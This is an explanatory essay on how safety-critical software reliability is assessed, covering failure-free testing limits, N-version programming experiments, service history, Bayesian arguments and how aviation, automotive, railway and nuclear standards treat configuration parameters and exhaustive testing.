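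**Judging the outputs.** Millions of tests need an automatic checker, which testers call an oracle. If the oracle misses half of the failures at random, the limit doubles to $6/n$. If it always misses the same kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal that kind. A false alarm makes the program look less reliable than it is, though engineers will usually investigate and discover the mistake.

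Mistakes in the requirements also carry over to any oracle built from them. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, its software had delayed the ground spoilers and reverse thrust because a requirement allowed them only when both main landing gear struts registered weight. Daniels and Tudor use the accident as an example of software that correctly followed an unsafe requirement. An oracle built from that requirement would have passed the software.

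A reliability claim based on failure-free testing covers only the version of the software that was tested. Ten thousand hours without a failure are much better evidence than ten thousand hours with ten failures that developers have since fixed, even though no known faults remain in either case. Counting the hours from before a fix is optimistic if the fix introduced a fault, but discarding them is pessimistic if the fix was good, as most probably are. Daniels and Tudor point out that the claim also covers only the hardware used in the test.

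Their main complaint is that the formula requires the same chance of failure every time the program runs, but most programs have memory. They describe a program with a 16-bit counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs without failure for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fails the next day. They conclude that the model is flawed for most software, although they accept that it might suit a simple interlock with no memory.

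Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, argues that their examples do not meet the conditions for using the model. Littlewood and Strigini also objected, in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. The critics have a good point about the mathematics, because four years on one calendar are not 35,040 random draws. If the testers set the clock to a random date for each test, one date in 1,461 would be a leap day, and about 4,400 tests would have a 95% chance of exposing the fault.

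The right test would also expose the counter fault. If the program runs ten times a second, the counter returns to zero after about an hour and 49 minutes. Tests that restart the program every hour will never find the fault, but a full 10-hour mission test will. To plan such tests, the testers need to know that dates and running time matter, which they would learn from the design. Daniels and Tudor are right that a total of failure-free hours doesn't contain this information.

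### Where the numbers are within reach

The computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had a much easier reliability target than a flight control system. It responds when something goes wrong in the reactor, so its target was a probability of failure per demand, originally 10⁻⁴. Engineers tested the system intensively before licensing, but their tests were not statistically representative of real demands, so nobody could use the results in the formula. Littlewood reports that experts weighed all the evidence and agreed that it supported only 10⁻³, which a reassessment of the whole plant's safety found to be enough. After licensing, engineers ran a representative test of 46,000 demands, the number needed for 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence.

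A modest amount of testing can also rule out very unreliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention a synchronisation bug that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch. The bug had more than a one in a hundred chance of appearing on any mission, so 300 realistic simulated launches would have had at least a 95% chance of revealing it. They argue that even a highly critical system needs this kind of testing, because nothing else gives high confidence that the system isn't very unreliable.

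In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argues that engineers can sometimes make a useful estimate of software reliability, and that without one they may spend money on the wrong component. His example is a system that fails if component C fails, or if software A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails with probability 10⁻² and C with 10⁻⁵. Analysts who cannot put a figure on software sometimes enter an absurdly small one, such as 10⁻³¹. C then looks like the only weak point, and the money goes on improving it. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, A and B fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, ten times the figure for C, and the money should go on that pair instead. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough to show this.

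He also timed such tests on a control algorithm already in service. His test rig ran 320 a second on each processor core, with the oracle taking most of the time. A claim of 10⁻⁶ failures per demand at 99% confidence needs 4.61 million failure-free tests, which one core could finish in about four hours. Some programs are small enough to test completely. Three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags have 2²⁷ combinations, about 134 million, and 32 cores could run them all at that speed in under four hours. For a larger monitoring program, engineers might still be able to run every input that should trigger a shutdown, which would show whether the program ever misses one.

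Ashmore accepts that the method has limits. For a program that runs continuously, 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours of testing, which he thinks is barely plausible. He doesn't expect standards to require a method that works only for some software.

### What the standards say about failure rates

Section 12.3.3 of DO-178C covers software reliability models. The committee noted that many published methods predict reliability from development data, such as code structure or the rate at which developers find defects. It gave no guidance on these methods because the available ones "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

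That wording concerns predictions from development data, not counts of failure-free tests drawn from an operational profile. The 1992 edition, DO-178B, which Littlewood quotes, was broader in scope but more limited in its objection. Its committee had looked for ways to set numerical limits on the errors that remain after verification, and found none trustworthy "to the level required for this purpose". The arithmetic supports that conclusion for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but gives no reason to distrust a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand backed by 46,000 failure-free tests.

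IEC 61508 is more favorable to statistical testing. Daniels and Tudor report, with disapproval, that it recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for validating systems at its strictest level. To demonstrate that level with 99% confidence, a continuously running control would need up to 4.6 billion failure-free hours. A protection system that acts only on demand would need up to 460,000 failure-free demands, which one test rig could finish in about 320 days at one minute per demand.

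Butler and Finelli thought their results left two choices for flight controls and similar systems. Regulators could relax the target to a level that tests can demonstrate, or give up measuring reliability by experiment. Butler and Finelli liked neither option. Aviation kept the target and relies on design assurance for the software. Littlewood complains that readers of DO-178B have to assume that its procedures are enough to justify 10⁻⁹ without any measurement. He agrees that good practice is necessary but says there is no evidence that it is sufficient.

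## Can other evidence make up what testing leaves unproved?

If a fuel control has run for 10,000 hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The target for a catastrophic failure is 300,000 times lower, which is too low for any developer to demonstrate by testing. Engineers have tried to make up the difference with extra versions of the program, years of service, the confidence they had before the tests, and the way the developer built the software.

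### Writing the program several times

Two copies of a program share every fault, so they fail together. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Computers run all the versions at once, and a voter selects the majority's answer.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculate what voting among separate versions of a program could achieve. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million ($p = 10^{-6}$). If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about $3p^2$, or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input a second, the system would have about a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing in an hour, compared with 0.4% for a single version. If the failures are not independent, voting might hardly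 help.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and an earlier experiment had exposed the ambiguities in the specification. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another, heavily tested program.

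Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, about 100 standard deviations more than expected, including two on which eight programs failed.

Four of the programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, accounted for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees.

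People can make matching mistakes without copying each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of all inputs are hard, and two programs each fail independently on 10% of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs, so if their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail together on 0.01%. But they fail together on 1% of the hard inputs, which is 0.1% of all inputs, ten times as many.

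Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the best-known advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. They blamed the student programmers' casual methods, the small size of the program and the inadequate acceptance test. They also said a more disciplined experiment at UCLA had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson (1990), in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults but never tested for independence. A voter fails when programs fail on the same input, which quite different faults can cause. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since run 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence.

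The critics could be right that a stricter process would reduce joint failures, but they had no data to show it. Knight and Leveson claimed only that failures were not independent for the problem they used.

Voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate from about one input in 1,400 for a single program to about one in 25,000. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly one in 900,000. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood accept that diversity is a good way to build reliable systems, but say it is difficult to work out how reliable a particular system is.

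Comparing two programs can also catch errors without a vote. In the Airbus A310's slat and flap control, the computers compared the outputs of two programs and disconnected the system if the outputs differed for too long. This was acceptable because the crew could land safely without the system. The method works only for functions that an aircraft can do without, and it still misses a mistake that both programs make.

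Coding agents have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance test, and 27 of those never failed in a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The average number of failures was 387 for a single program and 131 for a group of three that voted on each answer, which Ron and colleagues call strong evidence for the method. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and the other two programs in a group can easily outvote it. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake, computing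 the circle that passes through three points where the specification refers to the smallest circle that contains them.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve language models, several of them already old. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The best pair of models did slightly worse than the stronger of the two alone.

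Even a favourable experiment would not prove that versions of flight-control software fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, the rate of joint failures would be 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate is 10⁻⁷, a test lasting 100 years has only about an 8% chance of showing even one joint failure. Engineers who took the clean result as proof of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Experiments can therefore disprove independence for programs that fail fairly often, but they cannot confirm it for programs as reliable as certifiers want. Engineers would have to measure the joint failure rate directly, which takes as long as testing a single program.

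### Years in service

Section 12.3.4 of DO-178C lets an applicant claim credit for a program's service history. The applicant must show that the earlier use is relevant to the new one, that users reported problems reliably, and that later changes have not undermined the record.

A service record can be much longer than any test. If 500 aircraft carry the same program and each flies 3,000 hours a year, they collect 15 million hours in ten years. With no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is well within the target for a major failure condition and almost meets the target for a hazardous one, but it is 200 times the target for a catastrophic one.

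The hours count only if the record meets demanding conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, discuss these conditions for IEC 61508, where developers often want to "just put in the numbers" for software already in use. In one of their examples, a client has logs of about 10⁸ failure-free hours for an operating system, far more than the formula requires for the second-strictest level. But an operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started, so everything it receives between start-up and shutdown counts as one long input, and hardly any such input will occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how the client could show that the new use will draw on the same inputs as the old.

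They are more hopeful about protection systems that return to a fixed starting state after each demand, because each demand really is a separate trial.

The record must also include every failure. During a test, an oracle checks each output, but in service nothing does. Another fault may hide a failure, or a crew may reset the equipment and forget the failure.

A service record often loses its value as evidence when the software's use changes. Some programs have a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which they stop doing their critical job. Ordinary service logs won't contain that combination. If a new installation produces it once in 10,000 uses, the program will fail at that rate, however many hours it previously ran without failure. In one case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer,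 and the software soon stopped working properly.

Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the old and new mixes of inputs must be identical. This condition is stricter than necessary for a modest claim. A few new inputs can invalidate a claim of 10⁻⁸ without invalidating a claim of 10⁻³, just as omitting a rare situation from a test profile can.

A change of version causes a less obvious problem. Suppose everyone agrees that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one. Using the old version's record to set expectations for the new one then looks cautious, but it can be badly optimistic. To keep the numbers small, say that the old version had an even chance of being faultless and otherwise failed once in 10 uses. The developers improve it so that, if it is faulty, it now fails only once in 100 uses. The new version then passes 100 tests. An assessor who relies on the old expectations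 calculates

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^{100} \times 0.1}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9^{100}} \approx 0.000003$$

as the chance that the next use fails. Putting 0.99 in place of 0.9 and 0.01 in place of 0.1 gives the right answer, which is about 0.003, a thousand times higher. The improvement made the fault rarer, so 100 clean tests are much weaker evidence that it isn't there.

### Confidence before the tests

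If a program has run for some time without failing, an assessor who started with no opinion about it can give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. But most assessors know something about the program. They may have read the design, and may know that the program is short and that other people have analysed it thoroughly. However, the usual Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and no assessor has beliefs that detailed.

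Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. As Salako and Zhao describe it, the assessor states a few beliefs, and the method takes every set of starting probabilities that fits them and gives the result least favourable to the software. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to find the worst case across collections of inference problems.

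One useful starting belief is that the program may be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, take this to mean that it will never fail in a specific operating environment. Suppose an assessor gives a program a 90% chance of being perfect and says nothing about how bad it might be otherwise. The program then runs for 10,000 hours without a failure. If it is imperfect, let $s$ be the chance that it would have survived those hours. The chance that it fails in the next 10,000 hours is

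$$\frac{0.1\,s\,(1-s)}{0.9 + 0.1\,s}.$$

The numerator is the chance that the program is imperfect, survives the first period and fails in the second. The denominator is the chance that it survives the first period. A terrible program would almost certainly have failed already, and a nearly perfect one will probably survive again, so the worst case lies in between. The worst case is at $s \approx 0.49$, where the formula gives a 2.6% chance of failure in the second period. The assessor who started with no opinion would have said 50%.

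That is a large improvement, but most of it comes from the 90%. To claim a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in the next 10 hours after the same clean run, the assessor would need to start by believing that the chance of the program being imperfect is less than three in a million, which no feasible test can check.

Perfection is more useful in a system with two channels, either of which can keep it safe. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a pair in which channel A is too complex to be perfect, while channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system's probability of failure on a demand is at most

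$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5}.$$

Multiplying the two probabilities is safe here because a hard input doesn't affect whether B contains a fault. It was a mistake for N-version programs because a hard input makes both versions more likely to fail. The bound also allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does.

The assessor still has to estimate the two numbers, and the same doubts may affect both. Suppose the assessor thinks the problem was equally likely to have been hard, which would double both numbers, or easy, which would make both practically zero. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 1%, but the average of the products is 2 × 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻⁵. Burns and Littlewood argue that the estimates can be independent when the developers use very different methods for the two channels, such as measuring how long channel A takes and calculating the longest time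 that channel B could take.

### The development process as evidence

An assessor who is 90% sure that a program is perfect usually bases that confidence on its design and the work done to check it. Littlewood and other sceptics complain that nobody has shown how much reliability this work achieves.

In his 2001 paper *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*, John McDermid of the University of York argued that the standards prescribe techniques for each level without showing that those techniques achieve the failure rates attached to it. He said developers should instead produce evidence about the product itself. A committee of the US National Research Council reached a similar view in 2007 in *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?* The committee found too little reliable data on software failures, or on how well different development methods work, to judge such questions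 scientifically. It wanted developers to state explicitly what they claim about a system and support the claim with evidence, of which following a good process would be only a part.

Better record-keeping would help less than one might expect. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, points out that the final checks on safety-critical software should find no faults, and the software should never fail in service. Researchers therefore can't compare standards by counting the faults or failures each one prevents. Rushby proposes testing a theory instead, in which following a standard gives assessors some confidence that a program is free of faults, and that confidence supports a cautious prediction of failure-free operation. The software levels would then mean degrees of confidence that a program is fault-free, but someone would still have to find out how much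 confidence each level justifies.

Defenders of the process point to the service record. Airliners have carried software developed under the DO-178 series since the 1980s, and investigators have rarely, if ever, traced a fatal crash to code that failed to meet its requirements. This is better evidence than sceptics sometimes allow. If 27,000 jets each fly 3,000 hours a year, they collect a billion hours in a little over 12 years. If faulty code caused no crash in that time, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such crashes would be 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for all the software on an average aircraft.

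But the limit applies to crashes rather than software failures, and pilots and backup systems prevent many failures from becoming accidents. It is also an average over many programs, most of them mature, so a new program could be much worse. Nor does the record show which part of the process keeps crashes rare. Companies that follow DO-178C also employ experienced engineers and reuse designs that have worked before, and there is no fleet of airliners with uncertified critical software for comparison. The record therefore supports keeping the whole practice, but it is weak evidence for any particular failure rate for level A.

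Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people, but they do not clearly count against that record. The aircraft had a new function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high into the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The code met its requirements, which allowed MCAS to act on one sensor at a time and to start again after the pilots had countered it.

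The mistake came earlier, in the hazard assessment. Boeing had classed unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as major, assuming pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe does not forbid relying on one sensor when the expected effect is only major. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested unintended MCAS operation in a simulator without the other cockpit warnings that a failed sensor would set off.

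More of the other kinds of evidence would not have helped much. Three teams working from the same requirements would have written three programs that pushed the nose down. As with the A320 at Warsaw, an oracle built from those requirements would have detected no errors, and an assessor could have correctly judged the code perfect. Burns and Littlewood acknowledge the same gap in their own calculation, which assumes that the deadlines in the specification are right. If a deadline is too generous for stable flight, the aircraft can lose control even when both channels meet it.

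Design evidence gives reasons to trust a program on inputs that nobody ran. It also helps an assessor judge whether past service hours apply to a new use, and whether a channel is simple enough to be perfect. But all of this depends on the requirements being right and on reviewers noticing if the program departs from them. The requirements for MCAS depended on a belief about how pilots would react, and Boeing could have tested that belief by putting crews in a simulator with a failed sensor and all the warnings it would trigger.

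## What do the standards require for configuration parameters?

A configuration is one complete choice of values for the settings in a parameter file. Twenty on-off settings allow more than a million configurations, and the reasons for trusting the program must hold for whichever one a customer receives.

None of the main standards for aircraft, cars and railways requires developers to test every configuration. Developers must instead show that the code works with any values inside declared limits, or test it with the values they will actually use. Either way, someone must check the particular values that go into each product. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) comes closest to requiring tests of every combination, but these are combinations of inputs rather than settings, and applicants can take a different route.

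### Checking a file separately from the code

DO-178C sets separate requirements for parameter files. According to the FAA's guide to the changes in the standard, the high-level requirements must describe how the software uses each parameter data item, the item's structure, and the attributes of each element, such as its permitted range. The developer must also plan how to produce, verify and change the file, which software level applies to it, and how to keep it compatible with the code.

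Section 6.6 allows the developer to verify the file separately from the code if all of these conditions hold:

- The code correctly handles every file that fits the declared structure and attributes, and the developer has verified this with normal-range tests.
- The code also copes safely with files that don't fit them.
- Someone can verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce in the code.
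- The developer's records allow people to manage the file as a separate item.

Otherwise, the developer must verify the file and the code together. The FAA expects its engineers to confirm that the conditions hold and that the developer has a way to decide when a change to the file requires modifying the code or verifying it again.

Normal-range tests under DO-178C use representative values and boundary values, so "every file" does not mean exhaustive testing. The developer relies on the design for the values in between.

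For example, suppose a fuel control corrects a sensor reading with a table of 100 entries, each a 12-bit number. There are $2^{1200}$ possible tables, or about $10^{361}$. To find the correction for a reading, the program takes the two nearest entries, $a$ and $b$, and calculates

$$(1-w)\,a + w\,b, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1,$$

where $w$ depends on how far the reading lies from $a$ towards $b$. If every entry is between a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$, the result is too, whichever table the manufacturer loads. The developer still has to test whether the program really calculates this formula. Tables filled with $L$, with $U$, and with a mixture of the two would be good choices, along with readings at both ends of the table. A table that is too short, or that contains an entry above $U$, would test how the program handles a bad file. A few dozen files might be enough.

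This shows that the code handles any permitted table correctly, but not that a particular table contains the right numbers. DO-178C has two further objectives for checking those numbers.

### The right values, and all of them

The objectives are numbers 8 and 9 in the standard's Table A-5. Their short titles are so similar that developers asked how they differ. The answer came from a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, the Forum for Aeronautical Software, in *Objectives #8, 9 Differences* (2022). (The group's papers are for information and have no official authority.)

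Objective 8 requires the file to contain every element that the high-level requirements define and nothing else. The developer must also show that each element has "the correct value", is consistent with the other elements and has the attributes that the requirements specify. This objective applies at levels A to D.

Objective 9 requires evidence that all "elements of the Parameter Data Item File have been covered during verification." The Forum for Aeronautical Software compares this objective to structural coverage of the code. It applies at levels A, B and C, and at levels A and B someone independent must do the work. One way to meet it is to trace each element to the test cases, procedures and results that verify it.

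For the 100-entry table, objective 9 therefore requires evidence about the 100 entries in one file. It doesn't require testing the other values each entry could have had. Checking that elements are consistent with each other does involve combinations of values, but only those in the file that the manufacturer intends to use.

Ground systems for air traffic management follow a companion standard, DO-278A, which uses the term "adaptation data" for these values. The Forum for Aeronautical Software applies the same explanation to adaptation data, so the two objectives are the same.

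### A sensor map that doesn't exist yet

Sometimes the file can't be checked at certification because it doesn't exist yet. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) describes an engine control with a strain-gauge sensor that measures ambient pressure. The control uses the pressure to calculate fuel flow, and a sensor error can make the engine flame out, so the software is level A. The manufacturer calibrates each sensor over a range of temperatures and pressures while building the control, then loads the resulting map into memory.

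The paper says there could be "hundreds or thousands" of different files. A test rig could probably run a few thousand, but each map depends on the quirks of a sensor that the factory hasn't built yet. The applicant could invent a thousand plausible maps, and the next sensor might still need a different one.

The work is therefore split between certification and production:

| | At certification | At production |
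|---|---|---|
| **The map** | Its size and the permitted range of its values | The actual values for this sensor |
| **The code** | Whether it handles maps that fit those limits, using one or several sample files | No change to the certified code |
| **The hardware** | Whether the sensor's expected adjustment range matches what the software allows | The finished control, in its acceptance test |
| **The process** | The plan for producing and verifying later files | An approved manufacturing process that carries out the plan |

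The production files don't appear in the index that identifies the certified software, because the Forum for Aeronautical Software treats their values as manufacturing data. Level A software therefore uses values that the certifier never saw, but the certifier does review the applicant's plans, which must state which aspects of the file the software process covers and which the factory covers. Objectives 8 and 9 apply as usual to the sample files. For the rest, the manufacturer needs an equivalent process with its own approval.

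The acceptance test also checks whether this map suits this sensor, which the certifier could not have checked. If a technician loads the map from another control, the file may still have the right size and legal values. Comparing the corrected reading with a known pressure would be a good way to reveal the mistake.

### Wrong values inside the valid range

The Forum for Aeronautical Software warns about this kind of mistake in another example, the rigging data of a flight control system. These data describe how the controls of one particular aircraft are set up. The code normally checks that the data are valid, but "an error in the data within the valid ranges could have safety effects."

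Suppose the permitted correction for a control surface ranges from −5° to +5°. One aircraft needs +2°, but a technician enters −2°. The code accepts the value and calculates the surface's position with a 4° error. Testing the code with more values would not catch this mistake, because the code processes the value correctly, so someone has to check the entered value against the correction that aircraft needs.

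In this example, the maker of the flight control system would typically generate the file, and the aircraft maker is responsible for verifying it. The data does not qualify as user-modifiable, a category that lets an operator change values without going back to the regulator. That category is only for data that cannot harm safety, add to the crew's workload, reduce what the aircraft can do, or interfere with protected software.

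One aircraft manufacturer writes a separate specification for every parameter file. People check the specification by hand against the configuration the customer ordered, and against rules about permitted ranges and incompatible combinations of parameters. The manufacturer then generates the file, tests it as part of the new installation, and keeps the results in its quality records. The check for incompatible combinations can find only those that somebody has written down.

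Software tools do much of this work, and they can introduce or miss errors. If a tool produces the file and nobody verifies it against objectives 8 and 9, the developer has to qualify the tool under the criterion for tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software. A tool that only automates the checking falls under a less demanding criterion because it can miss an error but can't introduce one.

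Values can change after manufacture. Some engines carry a memory plug that stays with the engine when mechanics replace the control. The plug can hold thrust ratings and small corrections to the thrust settings, which mechanics may update under an approved procedure such as a service bulletin.

Certification is simpler when the developer knows the parameter values beforehand, but the values are then harder to change. For example, the tables that define how components exchange data over a shared connection are usually complete by then, so the applicant verifies them with the rest of the software. Changing a table later requires an analysis of the change, new verification and a new certification.

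### Software with optional functions

Parameters can also switch whole functions on and off. Section 2.5.4 of DO-178C, on option-selectable software, requires the developer to provide a way to prevent anyone from accidentally selecting a configuration that the authority has not approved.

Suppose a program has 12 optional functions, which allow 4,096 configurations. If the manufacturer sells only six of those configurations, it can seek approval for those six and design the software to reject the rest. The number of possible configurations then matters much less than the number of approved ones.

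Code for an option that is switched off is called deactivated code. The developer must show that this code has no harmful effect on the running functions. If the code runs in some approved configurations, the developer must set up a configuration in which it runs and test it there until it meets the usual coverage objectives.

This can still miss a fault in how two options interact. Suppose one approved configuration has a cold-weather starting function, another has a function for a second type of fuel, and a third has both. Tests in the first two configurations could cover every line and every decision in the code, so the coverage figures would give no reason to test the third. A requirement describing cold starts on the second fuel would give a reason, but someone would have to realise that the two functions affect each other and write that requirement. Developers who can run all six configurations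 would be wise to do so, even where coverage is already complete.

### Cars and railways

In the automotive standard ISO 26262, Annex C of part 6 distinguishes two kinds of data. Configuration data control how developers build the software, for example by including or leaving out a piece of code. Calibration data supply values after the build, such as an engine's idle speed, the map of its characteristics, or whether the steering wheel is on the left. (Both count as configuration parameters in the sense used here if they sit outside the program code.)

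Developers must specify the valid values, their units, and any known dependencies between them. The annex offers two ways to verify the configured software. Developers can verify the software over the whole permitted range and then show that the chosen data fall within that range, which is close to the main condition in DO-178C. Or they can show that the data are permitted and test the software with those data. Neither involves running every combination. The annex also requires a means of detecting unintended changes to safety-related calibration data, because correct values can become corrupted in the car's memory.

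Testing the software with the chosen data works well when there are few configurations and each lasts a long time, as on a railway. Signalling interlockings, which stop operators from setting conflicting routes for trains, often run the same program at many stations, with separate data describing each station's tracks, points and signals. A mistake in those data could let two trains onto the same stretch of track, even if the program has no faults.

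The European railway standard EN 50128 had separate rules for systems configured by application data. The supplier develops and approves the generic software once, then plans, prepares, verifies and tests the data for each installation. In 2023, EN 50716 replaced both EN 50128 and EN 50657, the standard for software on trains, and kept this division. The supplier has to show that the interlocking is right for the station where it will be installed, not for every layout that the data format could describe.

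### When a developer really can test everything

Section 12.3.1 of DO-178C allows exhaustive input testing as an alternative method but does not require it. The section is meant for software that is simple and isolated enough for the applicant to set bounds on its inputs and outputs. The applicant must define the complete set of valid inputs and outputs, show by analysis that nothing else can influence the inputs, and justify the test cases. Exhaustive tests can then replace some other verification activity. Ashmore's small program, with about 134 million input combinations, might qualify.

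The nuclear criterion is stricter about what the tests must cover, and passing them brings a larger benefit. The redundant channels of a reactor protection system often run identical software, which exposes them to common-cause failure. The NRC expects applicants to assess that possibility and, if necessary, to provide a different means of keeping the reactor safe. According to Muhlheim and Wood's *Technical Basis for Evaluating Software-Related Common-Cause Failures* (2016), 38 of roughly 100 operating US plants had reported potential or actual common-cause failures in their digital systems.

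The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2012), which guides the agency's reviewers, allowed an applicant to drop common-cause failure of a system from the assessment if the system was simple enough to be "100% tested". This meant that the applicant had tested "every possible combination of inputs and every possible sequence of device states" and verified all the outputs.

Revision 8 of the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2021) replaced that phrase with a list. The tests "may include" every combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic, and every transition between modes of operation. For analogue inputs, which vary continuously, they may include every combination over the operating range, as well as conditions above and below it. An unused input is exempt if the system can force it to a safe state.

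The current text of the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) has almost the same list but says "should include" instead of "may", which makes it harder for an applicant to justify testing less. The document is still guidance, so compliance is not compulsory. An applicant can also use diverse equipment within the system, provide a separate backup, or show that the plant would withstand the failure. The 2024 revision adds the option of arguing that the failure contributes little to the overall risk. The NRC says that digital systems generally cannot be fully tested, except for a few with relatively simple designs.

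The requirement to test every sequence is hard to meet even without analogue inputs. A device with ten on-off inputs has 1,024 input combinations and about $10^{15}$ sequences of five combinations, which would take over 35,000 years to test at a thousand sequences a second. But if the designers can show that the device has only four bits of memory, it has at most 16 internal states. Testing each input combination in each state takes 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tests, plus the steps needed to reach each state. These tests cover sequences of any length, because the next output and state depend only on the current state and input. The testers can rely on them only because they know the memory limit from the design.

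### Has anyone met the nuclear criterion?

Ken Scarola of Nuclear Automation Engineering objected to the requirement for analogue inputs when he commented on a 2020 draft of the 2021 revision. He pointed out that an analogue input has infinitely many test points over its range, and infinitely many upward and downward changes from any steady value. He argued that a finite set of tests could support a qualitative judgment about a less important system, but not the deterministic case that the most important systems need. The NRC kept the requirement in the final text.

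"Infinite" is too strong for the software, which receives each analogue signal as a number from a converter. A 12-bit converter can produce 4,096 different numbers. Three such inputs have about 69 billion combinations, which a rig running a thousand tests a second would finish in a little over two years. But if the program also stores the previous reading from each input, perhaps to calculate how fast it is changing, the number of combinations is squared and the tests would take about 150 billion years. Scarola's conclusion therefore holds for most systems with several analogue inputs, even though his reason doesn't quite apply to the software.

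He also objected that the draft covered defects introduced in manufacture. Ruling those out by testing would mean testing every manufactured component exhaustively, since one component may have a defect that another doesn't. The final version defines the common-cause failures it covers as those due to hidden design defects.

Muhlheim and Wood describe two cases that come close to the criterion, both judged before the 2021 and 2024 revisions. One is the US version of the EPR, a large pressurised-water reactor. Its priority modules select which command goes to a pump or valve when different systems send conflicting ones. The applicant committed to "100 percent combinatorial testing" of these modules, and on that basis NRC staff agreed that the applicant need not consider a common-cause software failure in them. The staff accepted a commitment to test rather than completed results, and nobody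 has built a US EPR.

The other case is a replacement module from Westinghouse based on a custom chip. Engineers built the chip's design from small blocks of logic and tested each block as they added it. They then ran 225,000 test patterns, which exercised all of the chip's functions and 99.8% of its internal connection points. NRC staff accepted this as evidence that the chip met the quality requirements. But testing every function is much weaker than testing every combination of inputs, since even 18 on-off inputs have 262,144 combinations, more than the number of patterns run.

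The term "100 percent combinatorial testing" is ambiguous. Muhlheim and Wood take it to mean testing every pair of values together at least once, rather than every complete combination. For ten on-off inputs, six well-chosen tests can cover all the pairs, while covering all the combinations takes 1,024. The EPR applicant may well have meant all the combinations, but the phrase alone isn't enough to be sure. Muhlheim and Wood also ask whether developers can test modules completely one at a time and then combine them, a question left open in the 2012 guidance.

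In these cases, regulators accepted very thorough testing of small, simple devices, but none shows that anyone has fully met the current criterion for a system with analogue inputs. Muhlheim and Wood point out that complete testing can't correct a wrong specification, so meeting the criterion wouldn't prove the device safe. They recommend always combining complete testing with a high-quality development process.

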